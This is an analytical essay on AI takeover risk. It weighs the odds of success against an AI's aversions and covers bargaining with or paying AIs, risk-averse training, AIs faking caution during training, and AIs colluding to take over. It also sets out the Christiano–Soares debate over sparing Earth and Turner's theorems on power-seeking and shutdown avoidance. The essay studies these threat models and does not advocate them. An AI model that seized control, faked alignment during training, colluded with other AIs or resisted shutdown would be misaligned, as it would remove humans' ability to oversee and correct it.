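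The last column includes inhibition again, as a dislike of taking over worth 0.01 on the same scale. This dislike makes no difference to the first two AIs but stops the third. It would stop the third AI even if success were certain, because taking over would gain that AI only 0.0099. To stop the linear AI at 99.9% odds of success, the dislike would have to be worth almost as much as the whole universe.

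Fear of failure can also raise the break-even chance of success. If the linear AI valued owning everything at 1 and failure at −1, it would need about a 50% chance of success to justify an attempt. But if its chance were 99.9%, the fear would lower the attempt's expected value by only 0.001.

Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature reaches its conclusion so quickly because it assumes odds like these. It imagines a superintelligence that can take over very easily by many different routes. Such an AI can ignore the downside of failure. It can also look for a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so that an AI unwilling to kill might find a takeover that killed nobody. All that is left to decide the matter is whether owning the world would be at least slightly better for it than the best alternative. (This is also the kind of agent for which Tarsney found predictions of power-seeking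 most reliable.)

An AI that dislikes lying, stealing or killing can still take over if it has enough routes to choose from, because it can pick one that avoids those acts. It can't get round a dislike of disempowering humanity this way, because every route to takeover has that result. The 0.01 in the table must represent a dislike of this kind to deter a takeover.

### Fight or bargain

People could try to change any quantity in the formula. Carlsmith distinguishes shaping an AI's motives from shaping its options, and points out that societies do both to prevent crime, by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks AI safety work has focused too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power or unable to do harm however bad its motives.

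Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that how likely an AI is to attack depends mainly on how the utility it expects from cooperating compares with what it expects from attacking successfully and from failing. If we cannot make AIs reliably safe, he suggested, we could still reduce the risk by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. We could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

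Salamon illustrated the idea in a talk with an AI in a box that thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It can instead cooperate and receive a reward, which she drew as a lollipop. If shutdown is worth nothing to the AI and the reward is certain, the lollipop has to be worth more than 80% as much to it as the universe for cooperation to be the better choice.

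Seizing control could be worth the risk for some goals. Salamon considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum of *n*. If *n* is small enough to reach with a trillionth of the universe, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If *n* is as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI will prefer the 10% chance, because it yields a hundred billion times as many copies on average.

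She argued that when *n* is far larger still, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources than the visible universe contains. Its chance of discovering such physics would not rise in proportion to its share of the universe, so it might settle for a modest share and a good laboratory. The argument is ingenious, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, because an AI with that much at stake might also want the whole universe even if that made its laboratory only slightly better.

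Salamon divided the cases by how powerful the AI is. If people are much stronger than the AI, they have nothing to fear. If the AI is so strong that its chance of escaping exceeds the chance that people will keep their promise, no trade is possible. Bargaining is useful only between these extremes, and the recent proposals are attempts to widen that range.

### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

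In March 2026, Redwood proposed finding out which of an AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, and satisfying them as long as nobody catches the AI undermining its developers. The obvious candidate is a desire for high scores. Developers could even compute a training update from a perfect score and then never use the updated model, provided the AI didn't care whether anyone used it.

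To find the right payment, developers take a typical task and fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They then look for a cheap reward, *S*, that makes the AI roughly indifferent between two offers:

- *S* for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for doing the task well;
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.

They repeat this across many kinds of task until they can predict the right *S* for a new one. From then on the AI receives *S* whenever it appears to cooperate.

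This turns the break-even formula into an experiment, with the sure reward standing for cooperation and the gamble for a takeover. Suppose an AI is indifferent between the two when the gamble has a 99% chance of winning. If it fully trusts its developers to deliver the reward, it should attempt a real takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99%. If it trusts them only 90%, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

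The experiment leaves out anything that only a takeover could provide. The prize in the gamble is the best thing that developers could easily give the AI, so we can't apply the 99% threshold to an AI that also wants the galaxy. Redwood accepts this and lists three ways the proposal could fail: the AI has wants that are hard to satisfy, it doesn't believe its developers will give it what they promise, or it is very confident that a takeover would succeed. Redwood expects that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control even if their easily satisfied wants were met.

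Redwood's worry that satisfying an AI's wants could backfire applies to an AI whose motives are, say, 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the 90%, the ambitious 10% drives nearly all of its behaviour. The AI would still be more cautious than one that had been wholly ambitious from the start, because getting caught would mean losing what the developers give it. Before satisfying any of its unintended wants, the developers would therefore want evidence that nearly all of them were easy to satisfy, which is much harder to show than that some of them were.

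The measurements might also be misleading. An AI may treat a lottery that someone sets up for it quite differently from uncertainty about its own abilities, and today's models often seem overconfident, readily attempting problems too hard for them to finish in one go. Some wants also cannot be tested honestly. If an AI wants its developers to store its weights forever, they will either do so or not, so they cannot honestly offer a different outcome in each trial.

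The post describes a simple version tried on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose between a $50 donation to a charity of its choice and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It mostly denied having such preferences. That may have been true, but in one trial the summary of its reasoning included a remark that it was not a reward-seeker, and the author suspected that the model thought such wants would be unwelcome.

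People who read drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a contented AI would still work hard. Some saw no reason it wouldn't, and others thought this problem would almost certainly make the proposal fail. A coding model that has already got its reward may give up sooner when its program keeps failing. Developers could train it to persist, but that might teach it to care more about the small extra reward and less about the guaranteed one, which is what keeps it from rebelling. But an AI that no longer worries about its score might do more honest work where nobody can check the results. Redwood hopes for this in AI safety research, where an AI might currently produce work that only looks good.

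### Training an AI to avoid big gambles

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes paying AIs for their work and training them to be risk-averse about resources. They argue that a misaligned AI currently has little to lose by trying to seize control. If it wanted paperclips and openly started making them, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so cooperating would be hardly better for it than a failed takeover. Under the proposal, AIs could spend their pay on almost anything they liked, and each additional dollar would be worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100.

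Paying an AI not to seize control would be prohibitively expensive if the AI were not risk-averse. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill put the world economy at about a quadrillion dollars. An AI that valued money linearly and had a 50% chance of taking it all would want more than $500 trillion to refrain. He thought a deal with such an AI might still be possible very early on, when its chance of success was perhaps one in a billion billion. At that chance, the expected value of trying would be a tenth of a cent.

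For the risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function of the form

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* controls how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The function never exceeds 1, however large *w* becomes. Suppose *α* is 0.01 and the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It doubts that people will keep their word, and gives only a 51% chance that they will pay what they promise, *x*. It will cooperate if

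0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which requires a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, this comes to about ten cents a day. With a much smaller *α* of 0.000001, the AI would treat $1,000 gambles almost as a linear AI would, yet about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation. A day's work from a superintelligence would be worth far more than that.

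It may seem silly to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe, but the preference is consistent. Nobody could exploit it by leading the AI in circles, like the driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago, so the AI would have no obvious reason to abandon it. With this particular curve, the AI's choices also don't depend on how much it already owns, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and its developers don't need to know about its savings.

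But an AI can be too cautious. One with a far larger *α* might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

A larger payment can't make up for a lack of trust. If the AI gives a probability *q* to being paid, its break-even chance is at most *q*, however large the promised sum. MacAskill told Wiblin that an AI has reason to doubt such promises, because it has no court to turn to if people break a contract with it, and it cannot easily tell a real offer from a test when people control nearly everything it sees. The remedies he and Thornley suggest include actually paying AIs both during and after training, and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. Promising small sums also helps, since an intelligent AI would know that people could easily afford them. MacAskill and Thornley also think distrust would protect the developers from rival bidders. If the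 AI thought an outsider was even slightly less likely to pay than its developers, the outsider could not win it over even by offering it the universe.

### Would the caution survive higher stakes?

The training would use gambles vastly smaller than a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and then testing on prizes up to $100,000, but they acknowledge "a huge gulf" between those prizes and a real chance of world domination.

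Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested part of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then examined whether the caution carried over to astronomically high stakes. Forethought reports that it did so substantially but imperfectly. This counts against the simplest worry, that a model would learn only to avoid risking a few dollars. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because a small model choosing between gambles could not actually gain control of the universe.

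A more serious problem is that an AI might fake its caution. If it already wanted vast resources and understood that it was in training, it could choose the safe $40 every time and wait for a better opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill say that developers would then be in trouble. They hope to instil risk aversion before an AI is capable of such a plan, and point out that another team made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously with only 32 training examples. A model that learns caution this quickly might also lose it quickly in later training, so I'd want to see whether it lasts.

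They also argue that the training should change an AI's deeper goals. An AI that values paperclips linearly, and knows it can turn each dollar into the same number of paperclips, will value dollars linearly too if it is minimally rational. Training it to be cautious about dollars must therefore change its goal, beliefs or rationality. False beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks, so they conjecture that the goal would change. The conjecture is reasonable for an AI that is not faking. An AI that chooses the safe $40 only to get through training would have kept its goal, beliefs and rationality, because in its situation the safe choice is the best way to get more paperclips.

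Risk aversion also creates a danger, because the curve flattens out at the top but falls steeply at the bottom. With *α* at 0.01, an unlimited fortune is worth 1 and a debt of $500 is worth about −147. An AI with this attitude to human welfare would care intensely about avoiding the worst outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill note that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of a worse fate. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

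Payment would help somewhat, because the AI could spend the money on making a catastrophe slightly less bad. If it expected a 50% chance of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, it would follow instructions that doubled the risk of one. At 90%, it would accept a tenfold increase. To follow an instruction that raised a very small risk a thousandfold, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay.

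A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that a cautious AI would give no warning, because it would wait to take over until nobody could stop it. A reckless AI might try early, fail, and alert everyone to the danger. The reply was that an AI could show compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage. I think the objection is still partly right. Governments would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than a paid confession, especially since the payment would give an AI a reason to make one up.

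### AIs that are too powerful to bargain with

Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain of success. If it puts its chance of taking over at 99.9% and its chance of getting paid at 99%, no payment will persuade it not to try. They suggest making deals earlier, with AIs that are less sure of winning. The same system might be less sure earlier in its training, when it could still suspect that any opportunity to escape was a test. Developers could pay such AIs to reveal their own misalignment, find security flaws and help align later, more powerful AIs.

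Much then depends on whether AIs will pass through a long enough period of uncertainty. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if progress is very fast, the first superintelligent agent could take over the world on its own, though he does not think this is obvious. By then, somewhat weaker AIs would have been strengthening computer security and watching for misbehaviour, and rival companies would have powerful AIs of their own. An AI that could easily defeat today's world might therefore face much worse odds at that point.

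This assumes that the other AIs stay on the human side. Carlsmith notes that AIs with different goals might agree to take over together if each expected to do better that way. Suppose ten AIs each have a 5% chance of taking over alone and a 95% chance together, would share the world equally, and have the utility function with a break-even chance of about 50%. None would try it alone. But a tenth of all resources is worth 0.99999 to such an AI, almost as much as the whole, so they would all join in if they trusted one another. The diminishing returns that let people secure an AI's cooperation with a small share of resources would also make it easy for AIs to agree on how to divide the world.

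## What human conduct suggests about mixed motives

Whether an AI would leave people in control depends on how much it minds taking control from them, and nobody can yet measure that in a superintelligence. Both sides therefore argue from human behaviour, because humans are the only agents with many goals whose conduct we know in detail. Those who doubt that a superintelligence would take extreme actions point out that most people pursue dozens of goals and still leave their neighbours alone, while those who expect extreme actions point out that humans have killed and captured chimpanzees and destroyed much of their habitat.

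### Robbing a bank

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his scruples outweigh the appeal of the money. He also thinks most people find world domination unappealing, so for them the prize itself has little appeal. In the ten-goal example, the first claim concerns the strength of the aversion and the second concerns the value of the prize.

Thorstad considers the objection that he is simply lucky to have such scruples. In his example, he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different genes, parents and upbringing, the objection goes, he might have had those values the other way round. He replies that this could not easily have happened, even if some people do have such values. That is plausible for a person, since most human upbringings discourage robbing old ladies. An AI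 has no genes or parents, so its training would have to instil such scruples. Thorstad thinks training would be enough, because an AI could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that disempowering humanity is worse than removing itself from the picture.

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can learn little from ordinary people's restraint, because they have never had the chance to act otherwise. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a smart friend who shows no wish to rule the universe, and points out that nobody has ever credibly offered him the chance. He accepts that some people would not press a button that let them take over the world, but expects them to be fewer than the people who now seem unambitious. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, he and Soares add that many people who seem lazy grab lots of resources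 in board games, and that most of them have no easy way to make a billion dollars.

The board game is a poor comparison for the bank. Players buy up every street on the board because nobody loses a real home. Their behaviour shows that lazy people can enjoy acquiring things, and Thorstad can accept this. It doesn't show whether they would do so at somebody else's expense.

Better evidence comes from a question close to the one about the button. In 1985, a researcher named Dodd asked 229 psychology undergraduates what they would do if they could do anything humanly possible and were certain that nobody would detect them or hold them responsible. Three raters classed 36% of the answers as antisocial and 26% as criminal, according to tutor2u's study notes, *Aggression*. The most common crime was robbing a bank, according to the revision site Seneca Learning. A few students chose murder, rape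 or the assassination of a politician.

So a fair number of students gave the answer that Thorstad rules out for himself. But they risked nothing by saying so, and it is easy to fantasize when answering such a question. In *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Fraser and colleagues observed behavior instead of asking about it, although their subjects were children. Hidden observers watched about 1,300 trick-or-treaters who had a chance to steal candy and money. The children stole significantly more when they were anonymous or in a group.

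These results make it hard to believe that having several interests is enough to keep people honest, since the students and the children presumably had as many interests as anyone else. Still, nearly three quarters of the answers in Dodd's study involved no crime, even though the students were completely free to name one.

A small minority willing to take extreme actions could matter more among AIs than among people. A town can tolerate a few would-be bank robbers because everyone else outnumbers them, but a single AI with decisive power might be able to take over. Yudkowsky notes that people who stop working after their first million do not prevent Elon Musk from existing. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

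Suppose 1% of superintelligences would try to seize power if they had the opportunity, and a hundred of them get it. If their values are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will try. But a hundred copies of the same model would share their values and almost always act alike, so the chance would stay close to 1%.

### Whether people ever have enough

If human wants could be fully satisfied at some modest level, that would be some reason to expect the same of other minds with varied interests. Most of the evidence on this is about money.

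In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans, which included yes-or-no questions about how they had felt the day before. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off. He used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment from "Very bad" to "Very good".

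Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the conflict together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they reanalyzed the phone data, tracing unhappier and happier people separately instead of averaging everyone at each income. They split the incomes at $100,000, roughly where the old plateau should begin after adjusting for inflation.

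Killingsworth and colleagues found the plateau only among the unhappiest 15 to 20%. At the 15th percentile of happiness among people with similar incomes, happiness rose with the logarithm of income at a slope of 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the second slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slopes were 1.33 and 1.21. At the 85th, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. They suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may be among the miseries that a high income does not relieve.

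When happiness rises linearly with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Median happiness was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is about four doublings, so each added little more than one point. If the trend continued, another ten points would take about eight more doublings, to an income of more than $60 million. The logarithmic goal in the ten-goal example has the same shape. The AI with that goal always wanted more power, but a 50-point aversion still held it back.

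Even the plateau among the unhappy is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When he let the data determine the shape, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. Any flattening seemed to start only above $200,000, where the data are sparse.

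Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, raised a different problem. The conclusion that more money stops relieving unhappy people's suffering follows only if income causes the differences in happiness and people would keep roughly the same place in the happiness ranking at a different income. But the unhappy people earning $250,000 may be quite unlike the unhappy people earning $50,000.

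Killingsworth has since compared his large sample with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129 people, and reports in *Money and Happiness* (2024) that the wealthy were substantially happier. He published the paper himself, and it had not been peer reviewed when Xataka On covered it in *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed*.

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people said $10 million or less would be enough. But between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were most common in Indonesia and uncommon in China, according to the University of Exeter's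 press release about the study, *Who wants to be a billionaire?*

We can't learn much about power from this research. The people in the happiness studies live under the same laws as everyone else, and none of their incomes gives them control over humanity. Bain and Bongiorno's question is about a person's own ideal life. Someone who needs $10 million for a house and a boat could still use $10 billion if she wanted to end malaria.

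The survey doesn't support the other side either. If between a twelfth and two fifths of people want unlimited money, and far fewer rob anyone, something other than satiation must stop most of them from doing so. It could be their scruples, as Thorstad's argument requires. It could also be police, rivals and a shortage of opportunities, none of which would restrain an AI that could easily defeat everyone. The students and the trick-or-treaters suggest that both scruples and external limits restrain people.

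### Chimpanzees, horses and hot dogs

Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, and malice has little to do with it. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Can the AI be satisfied*, people want land and wood. Enough of them are indifferent to chimpanzees, or care about them less than about other things, that the habitat disappears. Already having plenty of land doesn't stop people from taking the forest, because they can keep that land and take the forest too.

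The example of humans and chimpanzees is a good reason to doubt that varied interests are enough to make an agent harmless, since humanity's interests even include the welfare of chimpanzees. But the example compares an AI to an entire species. Millions of people each cleared a little forest or bought something that came from it. No one decided to trade the chimpanzees for timber, and those who objected to the combined effect could not stop the rest. A single AI that cared about chimpanzees as much as an average person does could consider the combined effect before it started, and might decide to leave the forest alone. Many AIs with different goals would be more like humanity.

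People keep some animals because they are useful, but usefulness has not reliably protected them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. He thinks cows have survived so far partly because we cannot yet rearrange their parts into anything more useful to us.

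Some optimists hope that trade would protect people from a superintelligence, because of the economic law of comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

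The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, but Freedonia could also take Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that trading with Native Americans did not always make Europeans richer than taking their land did. Likewise, if an AI could make more from Earth's sunlight than people could ever pay for it, the AI would gain more by taking the sunlight, unless it had some other reason to let people keep it.

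### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that such an AI would use Earth's living matter as fuel, because it contains more energy than it takes to extract. The AI would also enclose the Sun to capture its energy, which would freeze the Earth.

In a comment under the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the question is whether an AI would be completely indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend more than that fraction on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting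 gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

The AI with the linear tenth goal in the ten-goal example shows how small the cost is. It values each gigawatt at 10⁻¹² points. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10⁸ gigawatts of sunlight, so that light is worth

1.7 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 0.00017 points

The whole Sun is worth 380,000 points. Suppose the AI can, after all, take the rest of the Sun and leave the Earth its light. It would then do this if its dislike of killing people were worth more than 0.00017 points. An aversion of 50 points was far too weak to stop this AI from seizing the Sun, but a 50-point dislike of killing people would be about 300,000 times stronger than necessary to make it leave the Earth its light.

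People might therefore survive a takeover that they could not prevent, but they would lose nearly everything beyond their own planet, and very likely control of the planet too. Christiano's argument is about whether people would live, and it gives no reason to expect that an AI would leave them in charge. He adds that he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. He puts the risk of billions of deaths at roughly 50%, which he finds unacceptable, and says he would find 10% unacceptable too.

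The price of protecting chimpanzees also explains why caring about them a little has not saved them. Humanity already spends far more than $100 a year on them, but protecting them properly would mean giving up forest that people want now, and that would cost much more than a trillionth of our income.

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would give up very little by doing so. His example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't without a reason. Even if he gave away money at random, $77 at a time, he would be broke after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

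This is right if the AI is indifferent to people. But Christiano thinks an AI would be more likely to care about people than about something chosen at random, because people would have created it and dealt with it. He sees many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which we could be confident that it would not care at all.

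Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. But in his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity and lose interest in the original. He suggests that people who wanted to preserve nature might likewise change it deeply if they could, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky say that even conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony.

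So the two men disagree less than they seem to about whether an AI would have slight concerns, and more about what those concerns would preserve. Soares's comparison is a guess about human conduct, since nobody has had the power to redesign nature. National parks suggest that some people like a place best when they leave it alone, though we don't know whether they would feel the same if they could remove the parasites without any other harm.

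### What the sum leaves out

An AI would give up more than sunlight by sparing people. The table shows roughly what the AI with the linear goal would lose, assuming that its 380,000 points accumulate evenly over whatever period it cares about.

| What sparing people involves | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight | 0.00017 |
| A month's delay, for an AI that plans over a billion years | 0.00003 |
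| A month's delay, for an AI that plans over ten years | 3,200 |
| A one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything to people | 0.0004 |
| A one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything to people | 380 |
| Losing a tenth of the Sun to a faster AI | 38,000 |

If this AI counted the death of everyone on Earth as a loss of 1 point, it would accept any one of the losses smaller than 1 point to avoid those deaths, and refuse the others.

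Keeping the planet livable would slow an AI down because its expansion starts on Earth. Christiano guesses the delay would be about a month. He thinks pollution from rapid industrialisation is a much more plausible cause of death than the enclosure of the Sun. A month hardly matters to an AI with a very long view, but an impatient AI might find the delay unacceptable, and Christiano lists impatience among the preferences that could get people killed. This complicates the case for building AIs that care only about the near future, because they have less reason to seize control but would be in more of a hurry if they did.

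People could also be a threat, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them. Christiano thinks that might be true of a weak AI, but says a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people far below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter reckoned that giving every person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. That seems right for an AI that already runs a solar system, although people guarded this closely would have little control over anything.

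Competition accounts for the largest loss in the table. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it may win one of them a much larger share. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he suspects a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would have no rivals left to race, so it would lose less by sparing people than Christiano fears.

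An AI that is still fighting for control gives up more by sparing people. It does not yet control the Sun, so Earth's land, power stations and factories are most of what it can get. It may also carry out threats to make people back down. At that stage, people would be living on resources that the AI wants immediately, much as chimpanzees live on resources that humans want.

Christiano also suggests that an AI might treat humanity well in case it is in a simulation that rewards kindness. People value their own survival so highly that they would give up far more than a billionth of the universe for it. Wherever people kept control, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that treated humanity well. An AI that had really won could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. For the AI with the linear goal, a one-in-a-billion chance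 of earning a Sun's worth of resources is worth 0.00038 points, over twice the value of Earth's sunlight. Soares finds reasons of this kind relatively implausible. They favor kindness only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be rewarded for kindness than for doing something else, and it is hard to say whether a superintelligence would think so.

Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, so a slight preference could decide their fate either way, which is awkward for the hopeful side. If a concern worth a thousandth of a point is enough to save humanity, an equally small dislike is enough to doom it. An AI might slightly prefer a giant data centre where the Earth is, or it might not like humans very much. Christiano thinks war, weak AIs and preferences like these are all more likely to kill people than pure indifference is.

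Having more interests does not obviously help. An AI with thousands of slight concerns would probably have some that favour people and some that count against them, and the outcome would depend on the balance. Training gives some reason to expect more favourable ones, since no developer sets out to make an AI that dislikes its users. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time as 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way.

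### Whether a mind must get bored

In *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against a different hope, that a superintelligence would tire of a dull goal. Their example is an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. A person would get sick of this within days, but they argue that an AI would not feel boredom by default, because our taste for fun comes from our biology and ancestry. If it did feel something like boredom, different things would trigger it.

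Curiosity is useful to any intelligent agent as an instrumental goal, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants. The cube-making AI would have reason to test new alloys and look for new mines, and the more capable it was, the better it would be at this. But it would stay curious only as long as it expected to learn something worth the effort, and it would use what it learned to make more cubes.

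People get bored even when they have nothing useful left to learn. A factory worker who has perfected a movement still gets bored with repeating it. Boredom may have evolved as a crude way to keep us exploring. If so, an agent that could calculate when exploring was worthwhile would not need it. Even people do not get bored with everything they value. For example, few parents tire of their children being safe, although it is much the same every day.

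The human taste for novelty is weak evidence about other minds. Billions of people show it, but they all belong to one species with one evolutionary history, so they count for little more than a single example. An AI might still pick up something like boredom from human writing, but it would come from the AI's training rather than its intelligence.

Boredom also might not make an AI safer. An AI that grew tired of titanium cubes might move on to titanium pyramids, and would want the titanium just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with one drive a bit like curiosity and another a bit like conservationism, and some people see these drives as a sign that it is becoming humane. If it became a superintelligence, it might spend enormous resources on its strange version of curiosity while preserving a version of humanity edited to its taste. An AI that wanted endless variety for its own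 sake could never satisfy that goal, because there would always be something new to try.

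## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Human behavior may be a poor guide to how an AI would act if its goals are nothing like ours. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove what a rational agent would probably do when nobody knows its goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a junction, from which it can go to any one of three places and stay there forever. It cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its preferences, so we draw a value for each of the four endings (shutdown and the three places) independently from the same distribution. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one lies beyond the junction is 3/4. With 999 places beyond the junction, it would be 99.9%. The agent usually avoids shutdown because most of the endings lie beyond the junction, not because it fears being shut down.

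*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved much more general results of this kind, and most later power-seeking theorems build on its model.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts so as to make its expected total reward as large as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much it cares about the future: a reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Write *V*\*(*s*, γ) for the highest total that an agent with reward function *R* can expect when it starts in state *s*. The power of that state is

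POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the values in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets whatever value shutdown happens to have, which averages 1/2, so the power of that state is 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three values, which averages 3/4. (If the values ran from 0 to 100, the powers would be 50 and 75, but the chance of avoiding shutdown would still be 3/4.)

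Power in this sense is an agent's ability to get what it wants, whatever that is. One agent can gain power without another losing any.

### Why most reward functions favour open options

The toy case used random draws, but the argument works without them. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and one of the three places gets it in the other 18. So the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of the arrangements.

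Turner and colleagues' general proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown is best with one in which a particular place is best, by swapping the values of shutdown and that place. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so a single swap guarantees that, ties aside, at least half of the arrangements favour going elsewhere. The toy case has three such swaps, one for each place, which is why its ratio is three to one. The general theorems guarantee only "at least half", and the 2019 paper leaves open whether a million available swaps would mean a stronger tendency than one.

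In the paper, *X* ≥most *Y* means that, for any starting reward function, at least as many of its arrangements make *X* larger than *Y* as make *Y* larger than *X*. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions.

One of the two main theorems compares two actions, *a* and *b*, that an agent could take in state *s*. Each opens up a set of possible futures, and a future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The set for *a* contains a copy of the set for *b* if swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after *b* into one available after *a*. If so, and if the agent can reach the states in question only by taking *a* or *b* now, then for every discount rate

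P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P(*s*, *b*, γ)

where P is the probability that the action is optimal. Under a similar condition, *a* also tends to lead to at least as much power. For example, an agent might choose between two rooms with two spots each. In the right-hand room it can stay in either spot or move between them, while in the left-hand room it can stay in only one of the spots. Everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so most reward functions favour going right.

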